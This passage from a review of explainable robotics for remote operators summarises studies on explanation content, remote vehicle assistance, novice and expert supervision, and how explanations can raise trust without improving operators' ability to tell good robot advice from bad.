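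The group also worked on inspection robots for offshore energy sites. *Self-explainable robots in remote environments* (Chiyah Garcia, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations how to inspect a platform and explains its decisions in images and sentences. The images could help make up for the operator not seeing the site directly, since the operator can compare them with the robot's stated reason.

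Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, studied what an explanation should contain when a remote robot fails. They showed 238 people online videos of a simulated inspection robot at a gas station. Five of the seven videos showed failures, such as the robot running low on power. After each video, participants chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again.

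Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation. The table shows how reading it changed their answers, compared with a control message that only restated the robot's goal.

| Content of the explanation | Correct answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot failed to do | No significant change | No significant change |
| The failure and the events before it | No significant change | Rose |
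| The failure and its cause | Rose | Rose |
| The failure, its cause and the events before it | Rose | Rose |

The second row shows the most worrying result. An explanation in this group described the robot setting out, slowing to a stop and being unable to continue, but not why it stopped. People became more confident after reading it, but their accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. They evidently felt that a list of events explained what happened, even without the cause. An operator who suspected a steering fault might likewise become more sure of it if the rover reported only that it had reached the aisle, turned and followed the outer wall.

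The fullest explanation also produced the most trust, significantly more than the control message or the failure alone. But people had just watched the robot fail five times, and the study did not measure whether their trust matched the robot's reliability.

The 2018 finding in favour of brief explanations is compatible with the 2023 finding in favour of the longest ones, because MIRIAM's brief answers still gave the cause, "the vehicle is doing a GPS fix", and left out only the purpose of the fix. A designer shortening an explanation can therefore cut background detail first and should keep the cause. In addition, the 2023 participants were lay people, and Robb and colleagues expect that experts may find the longest version too wordy.

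In the most recent of these projects, Gavriilidis (2025), in *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, worked with three styles of explanation. For the rover, they might look like this:

- **Causal:** "I took the outer route because the direct aisle had a high reading."
- **Counterfactual:** "If the reading had been below the limit, I would have taken the direct aisle."
- **Contrastive:** "I took the outer route rather than the direct aisle because the outer route had a lower reading."

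The thesis evaluates which styles users prefer and compares explanations from language models with those from templates. In the abstract, Gavriilidis reports that some styles improve situation awareness more than others, but does not say which. The counterfactual style seems promising for prediction, because the operator learns what the rover will do if the reading changes.

### Comparing a manoeuvre with its alternatives

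*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) also reports a small trial of contrastive explanations with people who supervise ships. It uses a collision avoidance system that proposes a manoeuvre, which a human supervisor approves or replaces by taking control.

The system gives each possible path τ in a traffic situation *S* a total cost:

φ(*S*, τ) = Σ *f*(*S*, τ)

Each *f* is the cost of one thing the system tries to avoid, such as a risk of collision, a breach of the navigation rules or a departure from the planned course. The system chooses the path with the lowest total, τ\*. To explain why it rejected an alternative τ′, the software looks for the cost on which the chosen path has the biggest advantage, which is the *f* with the largest value of:

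*f*(*S*, τ′) − *f*(*S*, τ\*)

Suppose the system proposes a right turn and the supervisor would rather slow down. The costs below are invented.

| Cost | Turn right | Slow down | Advantage of turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Change of course | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| Change of speed | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 26 | 13 |

The chosen path's largest advantage is its lower collision risk, so the explanation is about that. Since a cost of 5 would mean little to a sailor, the software converts it into a familiar measure, the distance at which the two vessels will pass. The supervisor learns that turning keeps the ships further apart, but not that it also takes his ship further off course, because the explanation includes only an advantage of the chosen path. If he cares about the detour, he needs a way to ask about it.

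The software also prepares its explanations early, so the supervisor can read the reason for a manoeuvre before it begins. It simulates the ships' movements five seconds at a time, rerunning the planner at each step, until it finds the point where the system will start to avoid another vessel. Early explanations would be valuable on a slow link, as long as the predictions stay accurate for longer than the delay.

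Four experienced marine officers each judged four simulated encounters. The explanations helped them understand the system's objectives and were most valuable when several vessels were involved, but they could increase the officers' mental workload. Jose and colleagues suggest offering explanations on request or only in certain situations. With four participants, these findings are early feedback rather than a measured effect. The simulated system also received the exact positions of the other ships, so the study did not test whether officers would notice when a convincing explanation was based on a false reading.

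### Remote driving and remote assistance

For automated road vehicles, "remote operation" covers two jobs, remote assistance and remote driving, that need different explanations. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf et al., 2026) distinguishes them by how the vehicle uses the operator's input. It divides the vehicle's software into three stages: Sense, which interprets the surroundings; Plan, which chooses a path; and Act, which controls the steering, throttle and brakes. In remote assistance, the vehicle uses the input only in the Sense or Plan stage, whereas in remote driving the input goes directly to the Act stage.

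The operator's equipment does not determine whether he is providing assistance or driving. If a car stops because it has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, the operator might turn a steering wheel to show whether he would drive over it or around it. He is still providing assistance if the car uses this only as information about the shadow and does its own driving. An operator who tells the waste-store rover that an aisle is clear is also providing assistance, but he would be driving if he steered it through the aisle with a joystick.

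In remote assistance, the vehicle still makes decisions that may need explaining. It should tell the operator what it cannot work out and what it will do with the answer. The second part matters for safety, because an operator who marks an area as drivable may cause the vehicle to ignore an object it had detected there. The vehicle could warn the operator, "If you confirm that this is a shadow, I will not brake for it." Because of this risk, Shi and colleagues require continuous monitoring when the operator's input takes the vehicle outside the conditions it was designed for.

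The vehicle can also check, change or override a remote assistant's input. If it does, the assistant needs to know why, or they may keep sending the same instruction. In remote driving, the driver makes most of the decisions, so they mainly need to know why the vehicle handed over control and whether it is ready to take control back.

### What experts want on the screen

Expert ratings fit this distinction fairly well. For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine experts with at least a year's experience of remote operation, randomly assigning five to consider remote driving and four to consider remote assistance. Each expert rated 57 pieces of information as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2) at five stages, from automated driving, through the handover to the operator, and back to automated driving.

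Ratings for remote driving were 0.22 points higher on average, but the overall difference was not significant. The table shows some of the ratings.

| Information | Assistance: operator helping | Driving: taking over | Driving: operator in control | Driving: handing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Vehicle's predicted path | 1.75 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Highlighted obstacles | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
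| System's confidence score | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| System's explanation | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

For remote driving, the experts valued explanations most at the two handovers and much less while the operator was in control. For remote assistance, they rated explanations only 0.50 at every stage, which is surprising because the operator's job is to answer the vehicle's questions.

That score is weak evidence. With four raters, an average of 0.50 is two points in total, which a single vote of "necessary" would produce. The experts also rated only information that would stay on the screen permanently, and an operator who doesn't want an explanation always in view might still want one when the vehicle stops. Differences between the groups may also reflect the experts' backgrounds. For example, the remote driving group gave much higher ratings to talking with passengers, perhaps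 because more of its members worked in passenger transport.

Wolf and colleagues designed a display for remote assistance using only items that scored at least 1, which excluded explanations and confidence scores. They tested two versions with 36 people online, who guided a vehicle by clicking on photographs of a road. One version hid some of the information while the vehicle was driving itself. People found this version more usable and finished in 65 seconds, compared with 77 with the other. But everyone used it second, after practising on the same task, and a third noticed no difference between the two.

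### When a vehicle asks for help

Schrank and colleagues tested a fuller remote-assistance workplace with six monitors and a touchscreen. The 34 participants had the engineering qualifications that German law requires for the job, but 82 per cent had never used a highly automated vehicle. They handled three kinds of request from a simulated shuttle bus: deciding whether an unclear object was safe to pass, plotting a path around a parked vehicle, and choosing a new route after a road closure.

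In the first of these, the bus stops for a puddle that reflects the surrounding buildings. It reports an obstacle, and the operator looks at the video and tells it to continue. "I stopped because I detected an obstacle" is a faithful explanation because it gives the actual cause of the stop, but the belief behind it is false. The operator can correct the mistake only because the message comes with the video. This supports Luckcuck and colleagues' suggestion of showing an image next to the robot's stated reason.

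The workplace also suggested an action for each request, such as "Give Clearance". None of the three scenarios included a real obstacle that required the operator to refuse clearance. The study therefore can't show whether people would notice a dangerous suggestion, or whether an explanation would help them notice it.

To imitate the burden of other duties, participants listened to a series of digits while they worked. For each digit, they said whether it matched the previous one or, in a harder version, the one before that. People accepted requests in about six to eight seconds, and the extra task did not significantly change this. They took about seven seconds longer to resolve a request with the harder version than with the easier one. Resolution times with either version did not differ significantly from those without the extra task, but everyone had handled requests without it first,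 so practice may have hidden some slowing.

Schrank and colleagues concluded that participants had sufficient situation awareness even under the extra load. They measured awareness by asking participants to rate their own, which may miss errors they didn't notice.

### What expert operators say they trust

Louca and colleagues interviewed 13 operators, four from nuclear sites and three each from underwater work, bomb disposal and robot-assisted surgery, and asked what led them to trust their machines. The researchers scored each requirement by averaging points across all 13 operators, with 3 points if an operator treated it as a "must have", 2 for "should have", 1 for "could have" and −3 for "will not have".

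| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Thorough engineering knowledge of what the system can and cannot do | 2.54 |
| Tests in software, then on a physical mock-up, then in real use | 1.85 |
| Several camera views, fixed and movable | 1.77 |
| Warnings about the system's health, with documentation that explains the cause and effect of errors | 1.77 |
| Many hours of practice with few faults | 1.54 |

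The highest requirement is about what operators know before the mission starts. Short messages during a mission can't easily teach them this, but can build on it. An operator who knows how the rover's detector works can use the message "high reading in the direct aisle" much better than one who doesn't. Explanations of past decisions might also help during training, when operators have time to study them.

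Several requests were for explanations, although the operators did not call them that. Surgeons wanted to ask a system about its physical configuration, its health and the reasons for its decisions, and to compare the robot's estimate of its position with its actual position. Nuclear operators wanted to preview the arm's movements, which would help them predict what it would do in the same way as a message about the rover's next turn.

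Operators can also learn to work with delay. A fault gave one underwater team's arm a two-second delay, but after some practice the team could still replace components and connect parts. The nuclear operators said they would move in small steps and wait for feedback after each. They were willing to let the machine follow checked, pre-programmed movements through empty space, but wanted full control when it touched something.

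These interviews mostly concerned arms that people control directly, so the operators already knew why the machine had moved. People who supervise robots that choose their own actions may well rank explanations higher. Even so, Louca and colleagues make a good case that training should come before new technical features, since several operators had coped with awkward equipment by knowing it well.

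### Supervising several robots

An expert whom Wolf and colleagues interviewed pointed out that remote operation is profitable only if operators use their waiting time for other work, such as monitoring a fleet. This leaves them less time for explanations.

Suppose each robot asks for help once every *T* seconds, and the operator takes *h* seconds to deal with a request. With *N* robots, a request arrives every *T*/*N* seconds on average. The time left for any further explanation is therefore:

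*T*/*N* − *h*

In Schrank and colleagues' study, people took about 50 seconds to resolve the two longer kinds of request. If each robot asks for help every ten minutes, an operator with eight robots has 75 seconds per request, which leaves 25 to spare. With 11 robots, he has under 5 seconds to spare, less than the slowdown that the harder digit task caused. With 13, he can't keep up. Real requests also come in clusters, so he would sometimes run out of time with far fewer robots.

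An operator with several robots also needs a different kind of explanation. The people in Robb and colleagues' study had just watched the robot fail, so a history of events repeated what they had seen. An operator who has spent five minutes on another robot has missed those events. The operator could first get one line with the robot's name, its problem and the cause, then open a short history if needed. This would follow the 2018 finding about brief reasons while keeping the cause, which proved important in 2023.

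How long a remote operator can spend reading an explanation depends on whether the robot can wait safely. German law does not allow remote assistance of automated vehicles to be time-critical, so the vehicle has to reach a safe state by itself before the operator helps. The waste-store rover could also park while its operator reads. A drone with a low battery cannot wait as long, so its first message should include how long the operator has to decide.

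Mixed fleets add to the difficulty. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared three interfaces for monitoring hazards in a ground scenario and an aerial one. How well people understood the situation differed significantly between interfaces, but the demands on their attention did not. The aerial scenario was much more demanding, and people understood it less well. An operator who switches from a rover to a drone may therefore need more explanation while having less attention to give it.

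## Trained and untrained users: what they ask, notice and misjudge

Louca and colleagues interviewed expert nuclear and bomb disposal operators. Many people who supervise a robot, or have to help one that is stuck, will have had a few minutes' instruction or none. They may ask different questions, look for different signs of trouble and misjudge how well they are doing.

### Supervising a robot in a tunnel

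Jiang and colleagues had 27 people supervise the same simulated robot, all of them staff or PhD students from the Australian research agency CSIRO and Monash University. The researchers afterwards grouped them by self-reported experience. Eleven were novices, with little or no experience of AI, robotics or similar simulations. Another 11 were intermediates, who knew something about AI and robotics but were new to this simulator, and five were experienced.

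The robot explored four tunnels by itself and ran into trouble in each, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants watched on a 3D map and through the robot's cameras. They could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, when the simulation stopped. The researchers later resumed the simulation to find out how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

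| | Novices | Intermediates | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| When they intervened | Earliest | Later, closer to the failure | Later, closer to the failure |
| Area explored, compared with the robot alone | No significant difference | Larger | Larger |
| Confidence in their interventions, out of 10 | 7.0 | 4.17 | 6.8 |

Novices mostly reacted to things they could see, such as the robot stopping or getting close to a wall. More experienced participants knew that the robot sometimes freed itself, so they gave it more time to do so. They also chose better waypoints, which directed the robot away from the trouble spot. Novices and intermediates often pointed it in an unhelpful direction, and in one tunnel they sent it into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty.

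The robot gave no explanations, but two short ones might have helped novices. "I am stuck and trying another way out" would have given them a reason to wait, and "That passage is very narrow for me" might have changed where they placed the waypoint. The experienced participants probably needed neither explanation.

Worryingly, the novices were as confident as the experienced participants, with much less reason to be. The intermediates were less confident, apparently because they knew enough to see how much could go wrong. However, only 19 people rated their confidence, and all eight missing ratings came from novices and intermediates. The study design may also have encouraged overconfidence. The simulation stopped as soon as participants placed a waypoint, so novices who sent the robot the wrong way never saw the result.

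The group differences are best treated as provisional, because only five participants were experienced and the statistics probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 27 participants each supervised four tunnels, which produced 108 scores. The analysis of timing has 96 residual degrees of freedom, which is 108 minus the 12 combinations of group and tunnel. This suggests that the researchers treated all 108 scores as independent, as if each came from a different person. But a cautious novice will tend to intervene early in all four tunnels, so the comparison between groups rests on 27 people.

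The comparison with the robot alone is weaker still. The degrees of freedom in that analysis imply only one unassisted run per tunnel, or four in total. With so few runs, the lack of a significant difference does not show that novices failed to help on average. More clearly, some of their interventions left the robot exploring less than it would have alone.

### When the robot asks for help

Jiang and colleagues also asked participants whether they would help if the robot asked. Everyone said yes except two people, who had no preference. Most also preferred the robot to ask for help rather than wait for them to notice that it needed help. This preference appeared stronger among novices, but the effect of experience was not significant.

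The researchers nevertheless recommend giving novices clear prompts and interrupting experts less. They may be right, since a study with five experienced people could easily miss a real difference between the groups, but so far the data support a simpler design in which the robot asks everyone.

A robot can only ask for help with problems it detects. In the third tunnel, the robot never got stuck, but late in the mission it turned into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. It had no reason to ask for help because its software did not treat the choice as a failure. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, and on average the robot did better alone than with their interventions. A routine message such as "Going back through an explored tunnel" might have alerted people without the robot having to recognise a mistake.

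The content of a request matters too. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* describes a study of what lay people need to hear before they can help. Seventy online participants watched a simulated robot fail to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. There were six possible causes, including a hidden object, an object out of reach and a robot that had lost track of its position. Participants first diagnosed six failures without help and chose a remedy for each. They then diagnosed 12 more, either with no explanation or with one of four kinds:

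- the failed action, for example that the robot could not find the milk
- the failed action and the surrounding context, in this case that the milk was hidden from view
- the failed action and the last action the robot had completed, which was scanning the objects in front of it
- all three pieces of information

Explanations with context improved people's diagnoses significantly more than no explanation or the failed action alone. Telling people the last completed action also helped more than no explanation, probably because it narrows down the possible causes. A robot that has finished scanning, for example, has evidently reached the table. People improved most with the full explanation, which combined all of this information and was especially useful for faults inside the robot that they could not see. But each group had only 13 to 15 people, and the paper reports no significant advantage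 of the full explanation over context alone.

*Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020), an earlier study with 45 people, found that people chose better remedies when they heard the context of a failure than when they heard only the failed action or nothing. But both kinds of explanation made people more confident and made the problem seem easier. Robb and colleagues similarly found that lists of events raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. So if the waste-store rover tells a visitor only "I cannot enter the aisle", she may feel that she understands the problem when she does not. "I reached the aisle but cannot enter because a pallet is in the way" tells her what is wrong and how far the rover got.

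Sometimes the robot can identify the remedy itself. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* cites work by Knepper and colleagues, who found that requests succeeded when they specified the right object and the action needed. A rover that has identified the pallet as the only problem should therefore ask someone to move it. Context is more useful when the person has to work out the remedy.

A robot may also need a person to teach it something. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes an experiment in which people guided a robot arm by hand to show it how to move a mug. The robot asked for a demonstration with no guidance, after showing how it would move, or after stating which part of the task it did not understand. When the robot only shows its movement, the person has to work out what is wrong. If the arm tilts the mug as it passes over a laptop, for instance, the robot may not have learned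 to keep the mug upright, to avoid the laptop, or both. If the robot states what it does not understand, an untrained person can concentrate on demonstrating that part.

A robot's requests for help can also keep an operator informed. Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, studied ways of maintaining operators' situation awareness with a simulated robot on the International Space Station. The title suggests that a robot might ask for help it does not strictly need. This could keep an operator alert during a long, quiet shift. But an operator who discovers that many requests were unnecessary might respond more slowly to a real one, so a plain status report seems safer where it would work as well.

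### What less experienced people ask

Untrained people also ask robots questions, often simple ones. Using the collection of 1,893 questions about household robots, Wachowiak and colleagues compared what was asked by 76 people who rated their experience with robots from 1 to 3 out of 7 and by 24 who rated it from 4 to 7. Questions about what the robot had done made up 23.3 per cent of the less experienced group's questions and 15.7 per cent of the other group's. Questions about the surroundings, such as whether any food had expired, made up 9.8 and 3.1 per cent respectively.

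The more experienced group asked more about potential problems (by 4.6 percentage points) and how the robot made decisions (by 3.5 points). They also asked more about its abilities and its "mental state", which covers both its understanding of the task and whether it enjoys the work. These differences make sense, since someone who knows roughly what robots do is more likely to wonder when they fail. But the researchers don't report whether the differences are statistically significant. The more experienced group also asked only about 14 questions concerning the surroundings, so a few talkative people could have changed the result.

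What participants had seen seems to have affected their questions more than their experience did. Each participant watched four or five videos of robots at work and read two short lists of what a robot had done while its owner was out. Questions about what the robot had done made up 16 per cent of the questions after videos and 36 per cent after lists. This 20-point gap is much larger than the 7.6-point gap between the experience groups, although the videos and lists also covered different events. A remote operator who returns to a robot after an hour is in a similar position to someone reading a list, so even an expert may first need the simple facts that a novice would ask for.

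Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was for the robot to be able to answer each of their questions. Questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something and how it would detect its own mistakes, scored highest. Their score was 4.01 after the researchers allowed for differences between people and scenes. Why-questions scored 3.58, the second-lowest of the 12 categories. The difference between these two scores was statistically significant, though no category scored below 3.5.

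People may still find reasons useful in other situations. Most of the scenes showed robots doing chores successfully, and people want reasons mainly when a robot surprises them. Before they trust a robot in their kitchen, they care more about what it will do when something goes wrong than about its reasons. Showing them this requires something like the rover's dry run for the nuclear inspector.

People with a more positive view of robots thought it more important for robots to be able to answer their questions, with correlations of 0.33 for personal attitudes and 0.32 for attitudes to robots in society. The correlation with experience was weaker, at 0.19, and not significant. Designers therefore have little reason to assume that experienced users will care less about getting an answer.

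### The same number as a score or a percentage

Novices and experts differ more sharply over how an answer is worded. Many robots learn by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward when they succeed. Such a robot stores a Q-value for each action, its estimate of the total reward that will follow. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations that quote the Q-value with explanations that give a probability of success.

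Participants in an online study rated the usefulness of explanations of a robot's actions from 0 to 10. In one example, the robot turned right in a set of rooms on its way to a table. The technical explanation was that turning right had a Q-value of 0.621. The other explanation was that turning right gave the robot an 89.7 per cent probability of reaching the table. Of the 183 people in the analysis, 84 had rated their own expertise in machine learning from 0 to 2 out of 10, and 22 had rated it from 8 to 10.

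| | Q-value | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts (84) | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| Experts (22) | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The non-experts evidently found the Q-values almost useless. Experts accepted either measure but slightly preferred the probabilities, which are therefore the better choice for a designer who must use one measure for everybody. Non-experts also gave somewhat higher ratings to answers that compared the chosen action with an alternative, while experts slightly preferred answers about the chosen action alone.

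However, the ratings tell us little about how well people understood the robot. One of the methods that Cruz and colleagues use calculates the probability of success directly from the Q-value:

*P* ≈ ½ log₁₀(*Q* / *R*) + 1

Here *Q* is the Q-value and *R* is the total reward for finishing the task. The result cannot go below 0 or above 1. With *Q* = 0.621 and *R* = 1, the formula gives 0.897, the 89.7 per cent in the example. The two explanations therefore contain the same information on different scales.

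A percentage is easier to read, but people will take 90 per cent to mean that the robot succeeds about nine times in ten. The formula does not guarantee this, so engineers should compare the percentages with how often the robot succeeds. Neither version includes the reason one route is better than another, so a visitor who hears that the outer route has a 90 per cent chance of success does not learn about the radiation in the aisle.

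The experts' ratings are also a little odd. They gave an average of 7.41 to technical answers about a single action, such as a robot moving east "because it has a Q-value of -0.411". Even a specialist cannot tell from this number why the robot moved east without knowing the values of the other actions. Perhaps some of the experts overrated their expertise, or perhaps they were rating how familiar the language sounded.

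### People who follow the robot's stated confidence

A robot can also give people an estimate, in advance, of how well it will perform. Jiang and colleagues cite Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, as evidence that novices ignored a robot's stated confidence. According to that paper's abstract, however, the robot's reports helped people decide when to rely on it. A more detailed companion paper on the same study, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), does not divide participants into novices and experts, so it cannot show whether novices in particular ignored the reports.

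In the study, 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could drive it themselves or switch to automatic control at any time. Craters ended the task, and debris could push the robot off course under automatic control. Participants earned a bonus that shrank if they failed, gave up or drove manually, so they had a reason to use automatic control when they thought it would work.

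Before each task, the robot's software ran 100 simulations of the journey and compared the rewards above an acceptable level with those below it. It turned the result into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", and reported, for example, that the robot had "good confidence" in reaching the goal. Some participants got these reports, while others got reports with labels that the software picked at random. Everyone also did some tasks without a report.

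People failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. They also gave up more often, which may have been sensible when the robot warned of a difficult route. To find out how much people relied on the robot, the researchers compared the number of moves it made (*r*) with the number the person made (*p*):

(*r* − *p*) / (*r* + *p*)

The result is 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the person does. For a journey with 15 robot moves and 5 manual moves, it is 0.5. People left more of the driving to the robot when it reported at least fair confidence than when it reported bad or very bad confidence.

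They tended to do this even when the reports were random. Some people kept using automatic control after poor reports, though much less often. This is the closest result to the claim that novices ignored the robot. Believing a worthless report seems to have been a bigger problem than ignoring a good one.

All the participants had learned what the labels meant and completed a short quiz and a practice round before they started. Someone who meets a robot for the first time gets no such preparation and may not know that "good" compares the likely results with a level somebody has chosen, or that it applies only while the robot is driving itself. An engineer could make the message clearer by including what the robot is likely to do and what might stop it, for example "I will probably reach the goal, but there may be craters in the unexplored area."

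### Estimating skill from behaviour

If novices need more help than experts, a robot could try to work out whether a user is a novice or an expert. Several research groups have tried to estimate skill from what people do, because asking them how confident they feel would be a poor method. Jiang and colleagues' novices and experienced participants reported nearly the same confidence.

*An Adjustable Autonomy Paradigm For Adapting To Expert-Novice Differences* (Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar, 2013) models a person's skill at steering robots and changes how much the robots do by themselves. According to Jiang and colleagues, its software groups people by measures such as how long they take to finish a task and how often they send commands, then gives them more support where they are weak.

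Milliken and Hollinger update the estimate after each action. When a person does something that the software expects from an expert, the probability that they are an expert goes up, and when they do something typical of a beginner, it goes down. Bayes' rule is a standard way to calculate such a change:

P(expert | action) = P(action | expert) × P(expert) / P(action)

Suppose the rover pauses in front of a pallet. In this invented example, experts wait at least 20 seconds before intervening 60 per cent of the time, and novices do so 20 per cent of the time. The rover starts by assuming that its operator is equally likely to be either. If he waits, the probability that he is an expert rises to 75 per cent:

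0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

If he waits again, it rises to 90 per cent. If he steps in at once the third time, it falls to about 82 per cent, because experts sometimes do that too.

Another sign of skill is how closely a person's commands resemble those of experts. *Adaptor* (2026), which describes a system that helps people control robots remotely, reports that operators' inputs move towards expert patterns as they gain experience. Software could measure this similarity continuously without interrupting the operator.

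Using any of these methods can lead to mistaking the effect of a situation for a person's skill. In the tunnel study, the effect size for intervention timing was about three times as large for the choice of tunnel (0.31) as for experience (0.10). Someone may step in early because the robot is obviously in trouble. The example would therefore need different probabilities for a pallet, a steep slope and a failed sensor, and estimating them would require recordings of experts and novices in each situation.

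A worker may also step in early because she knows something the robot doesn't. If she has just seen a drum leak in the next aisle, stopping the rover immediately is what an expert would do, but software that treats patience as a sign of expertise would count it as a beginner's mistake. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar problem in research that identifies the best robot teachers by how few corrections they make, since a person who makes few corrections may just be easily satisfied.

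The explanations can also distort the estimate. If a novice waits because of an explanation that the rover is about to free itself, he will look more like an expert. The software may then shorten its explanations, leading him to intervene early again. To avoid this, the software would have to account for the explanations he received before he acted. A simpler precaution is to let people see and change the level of detail the robot has set for them.

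### The trouble with fixed labels

One alternative is to label each person once, from a questionnaire or a job title, but a label from someone's first day could easily be wrong by the end of the week because people improve with practice. *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019) describes remote users who learned to control robot arms by moving a phone. Their skill varied widely, but they all tended to get faster with practice. They moved the phone about as much as before, so they had not simply started making the same movements more quickly.

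Experts can also differ from each other. *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (2020) compared four interfaces, A to D, with two groups of expert operators. Both groups' workload scores ranked D as less demanding than A, and A as less demanding than B, but C was the second least demanding for one group and the most demanding for the other. A designer who tested C with only the first group could reasonably have recommended it for experts in general.

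Researchers also define these words differently. The experienced people in the tunnel study had used its simulator for at least a year. Cruz and colleagues' experts rated their own knowledge of machine learning highly, which is not the same as knowing a particular robot. Only four of the 100 people in Wachowiak and colleagues' study had programmed a robot, so at least 20 of the 24 in the more experienced group had not. Most of that group might have counted as novices in the tunnel study. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* uses performance instead of background to identify novices. It leaves out ten people who diagnosed every failure correctly before hearing any explanations, on the assumption that they were not novices.

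It is risky to combine these findings into a single picture of "the novice", because the people who asked simple questions about household robots may differ from those who intervened too early in a tunnel. For the same reason, representing a person's expertise as a more or less detailed version of the robot's model can work better than labelling them a novice or an expert, since the software then searches for the specific fact that the person is missing.

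A robot could separately estimate whether a person can handle the controls, knows how the robot usually behaves, and knows the site. An electrician on her first day in the waste store might struggle with the controls and know little about how the rover usually behaves, but know exactly which cable it is about to drive over.

### Training the person instead

Jiang and colleagues suggest that robots should adapt to people, instead of every operator having to learn to behave like an expert. This is reasonable, since their experienced participants had used the simulator for one to five years. But novices could avoid some of the mistakes in the study without becoming experts. For example, they might have learned to wait if they had spent ten minutes watching the robot free itself from a wall.

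*Why robots should be technical* (2020) argues for teaching users a few technical ideas about how a robot is built, so they form a more accurate mental model. The rover's users might learn, for example, that it detects radiation and obstacles with different sensors, and that its map can be out of date. The paper also describes a study by Cakmak and Takayama, who compared a manual, a video and a tutorial for people learning to program a robot by demonstration. Videos of a person interacting with the robot worked best.

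People may also learn better by making mistakes than by listening to explanations. In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) gave 55 people with no knowledge of the task a simulated nuclear power plant to run. They had 30 minutes to discover its goals and rules by moving control rods, adding water and watching what happened. Twenty-two could ask an expert computer program what it would do next and why, another 22 could ask a humanoid robot, and 11 had no help. Everyone then had ten minutes to run the plant as well as they could and took a test of what they had learned.

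People who worked alone learned more than those assisted by a computer or a robot, possibly because someone who can ask for the next move doesn't have to find out what a wrong move would do. Half of each assisted group got ordinary causal explanations, and the other half got contrastive ones tailored to the person. The computer's tailored explanations helped people finish faster. The robot's made people more inclined to follow its suggestions but didn't help them finish faster.

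The unaided group was small, and the computer group took part in Germany while the others were in Italy, so the comparison is imperfect. Simulated practice should let robot operators make poor interventions and see the consequences without damaging real equipment. The tunnel study did not allow this. An explanation of a mistake will probably mean more to operators after they have sent a simulated rover the wrong way.

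Practice could also address the problem with random confidence reports. Learning what "good confidence" means does not teach operators when to doubt it. They could supervise simulated robots, some giving accurate reports and some inaccurate ones, and find out afterwards which were which. This would give them experience checking a report against the map instead of just obeying it.

Whether training is worth the time depends partly on how often a person will use it. If a ten-minute lesson lets the rover leave out 20 seconds of background each time it asks for help, it takes 30 requests to recover the time spent on the lesson. An operator who gets a request every ten minutes would reach that point in five hours. A visitor on a half-hour tour never would, and so needs a robot that uses plain language from the start.

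Training is also the better choice for facts that are always true of the robot, especially if people will have no time to read about them later. For example, the mine workers who tried to board paused haul trucks needed to understand exception mode before they went near one. But however well training has taught the operator about the rover, he still depends on its explanation to learn that there is a pallet in the corridor this morning.

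## Whether explanations improve trust and performance

Studies of explanations often combine measures of whether operators find an explanation helpful, whether they understand the robot, and whether they follow it only when it is right. A paper can therefore report a success that makes little difference on site. For example, an operator may find a rover's message that a pallet is blocking the corridor helpful without learning how the rover chooses its routes. An operator who understands the rover well may still follow it when it has misidentified a shadow as a pallet.

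### Four outcomes that can come apart

| Outcome | Usual measure | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of satisfaction or preference | The explanation may be false |
| Understanding the robot | Self-ratings, or tests of predicting what it will do | Self-ratings can rise when people have learned nothing |
| Relying on the robot correctly | How often people follow its good and its bad advice | People may take too long to decide |
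| Doing the task better | Errors, time, completed missions | People may succeed by being cautious and ignoring the robot |

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the robot. These ratings are opinions, and they can rise while people get worse at judging when to follow the robot. In the invented example below, a rover tells its operator 100 times that an aisle is safe to enter, and it is right 80 times. Engineers then add fluent reasons to its advice.

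| | Advice alone | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's average trust, out of 7 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Times he follows good advice, out of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Times he follows bad advice, out of 20 | 6 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 76 |

A simple measure of calibration is the share of good advice he follows minus the share of bad advice he follows. With advice alone, he follows 80% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, a gap of 50 percentage points. With reasons added, he follows 90% of the good and 80% of the bad, a gap of 10 points, so he can barely tell good advice from bad.

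The robot's reasons would look like an improvement on a trust survey. The operator makes about as many correct decisions as before, because he accepts more good advice and more bad advice. But he now sends people into a contaminated aisle 16 times instead of 6. Researchers can detect this only if the robot they test is sometimes wrong, since following a perfect robot more often is always better.

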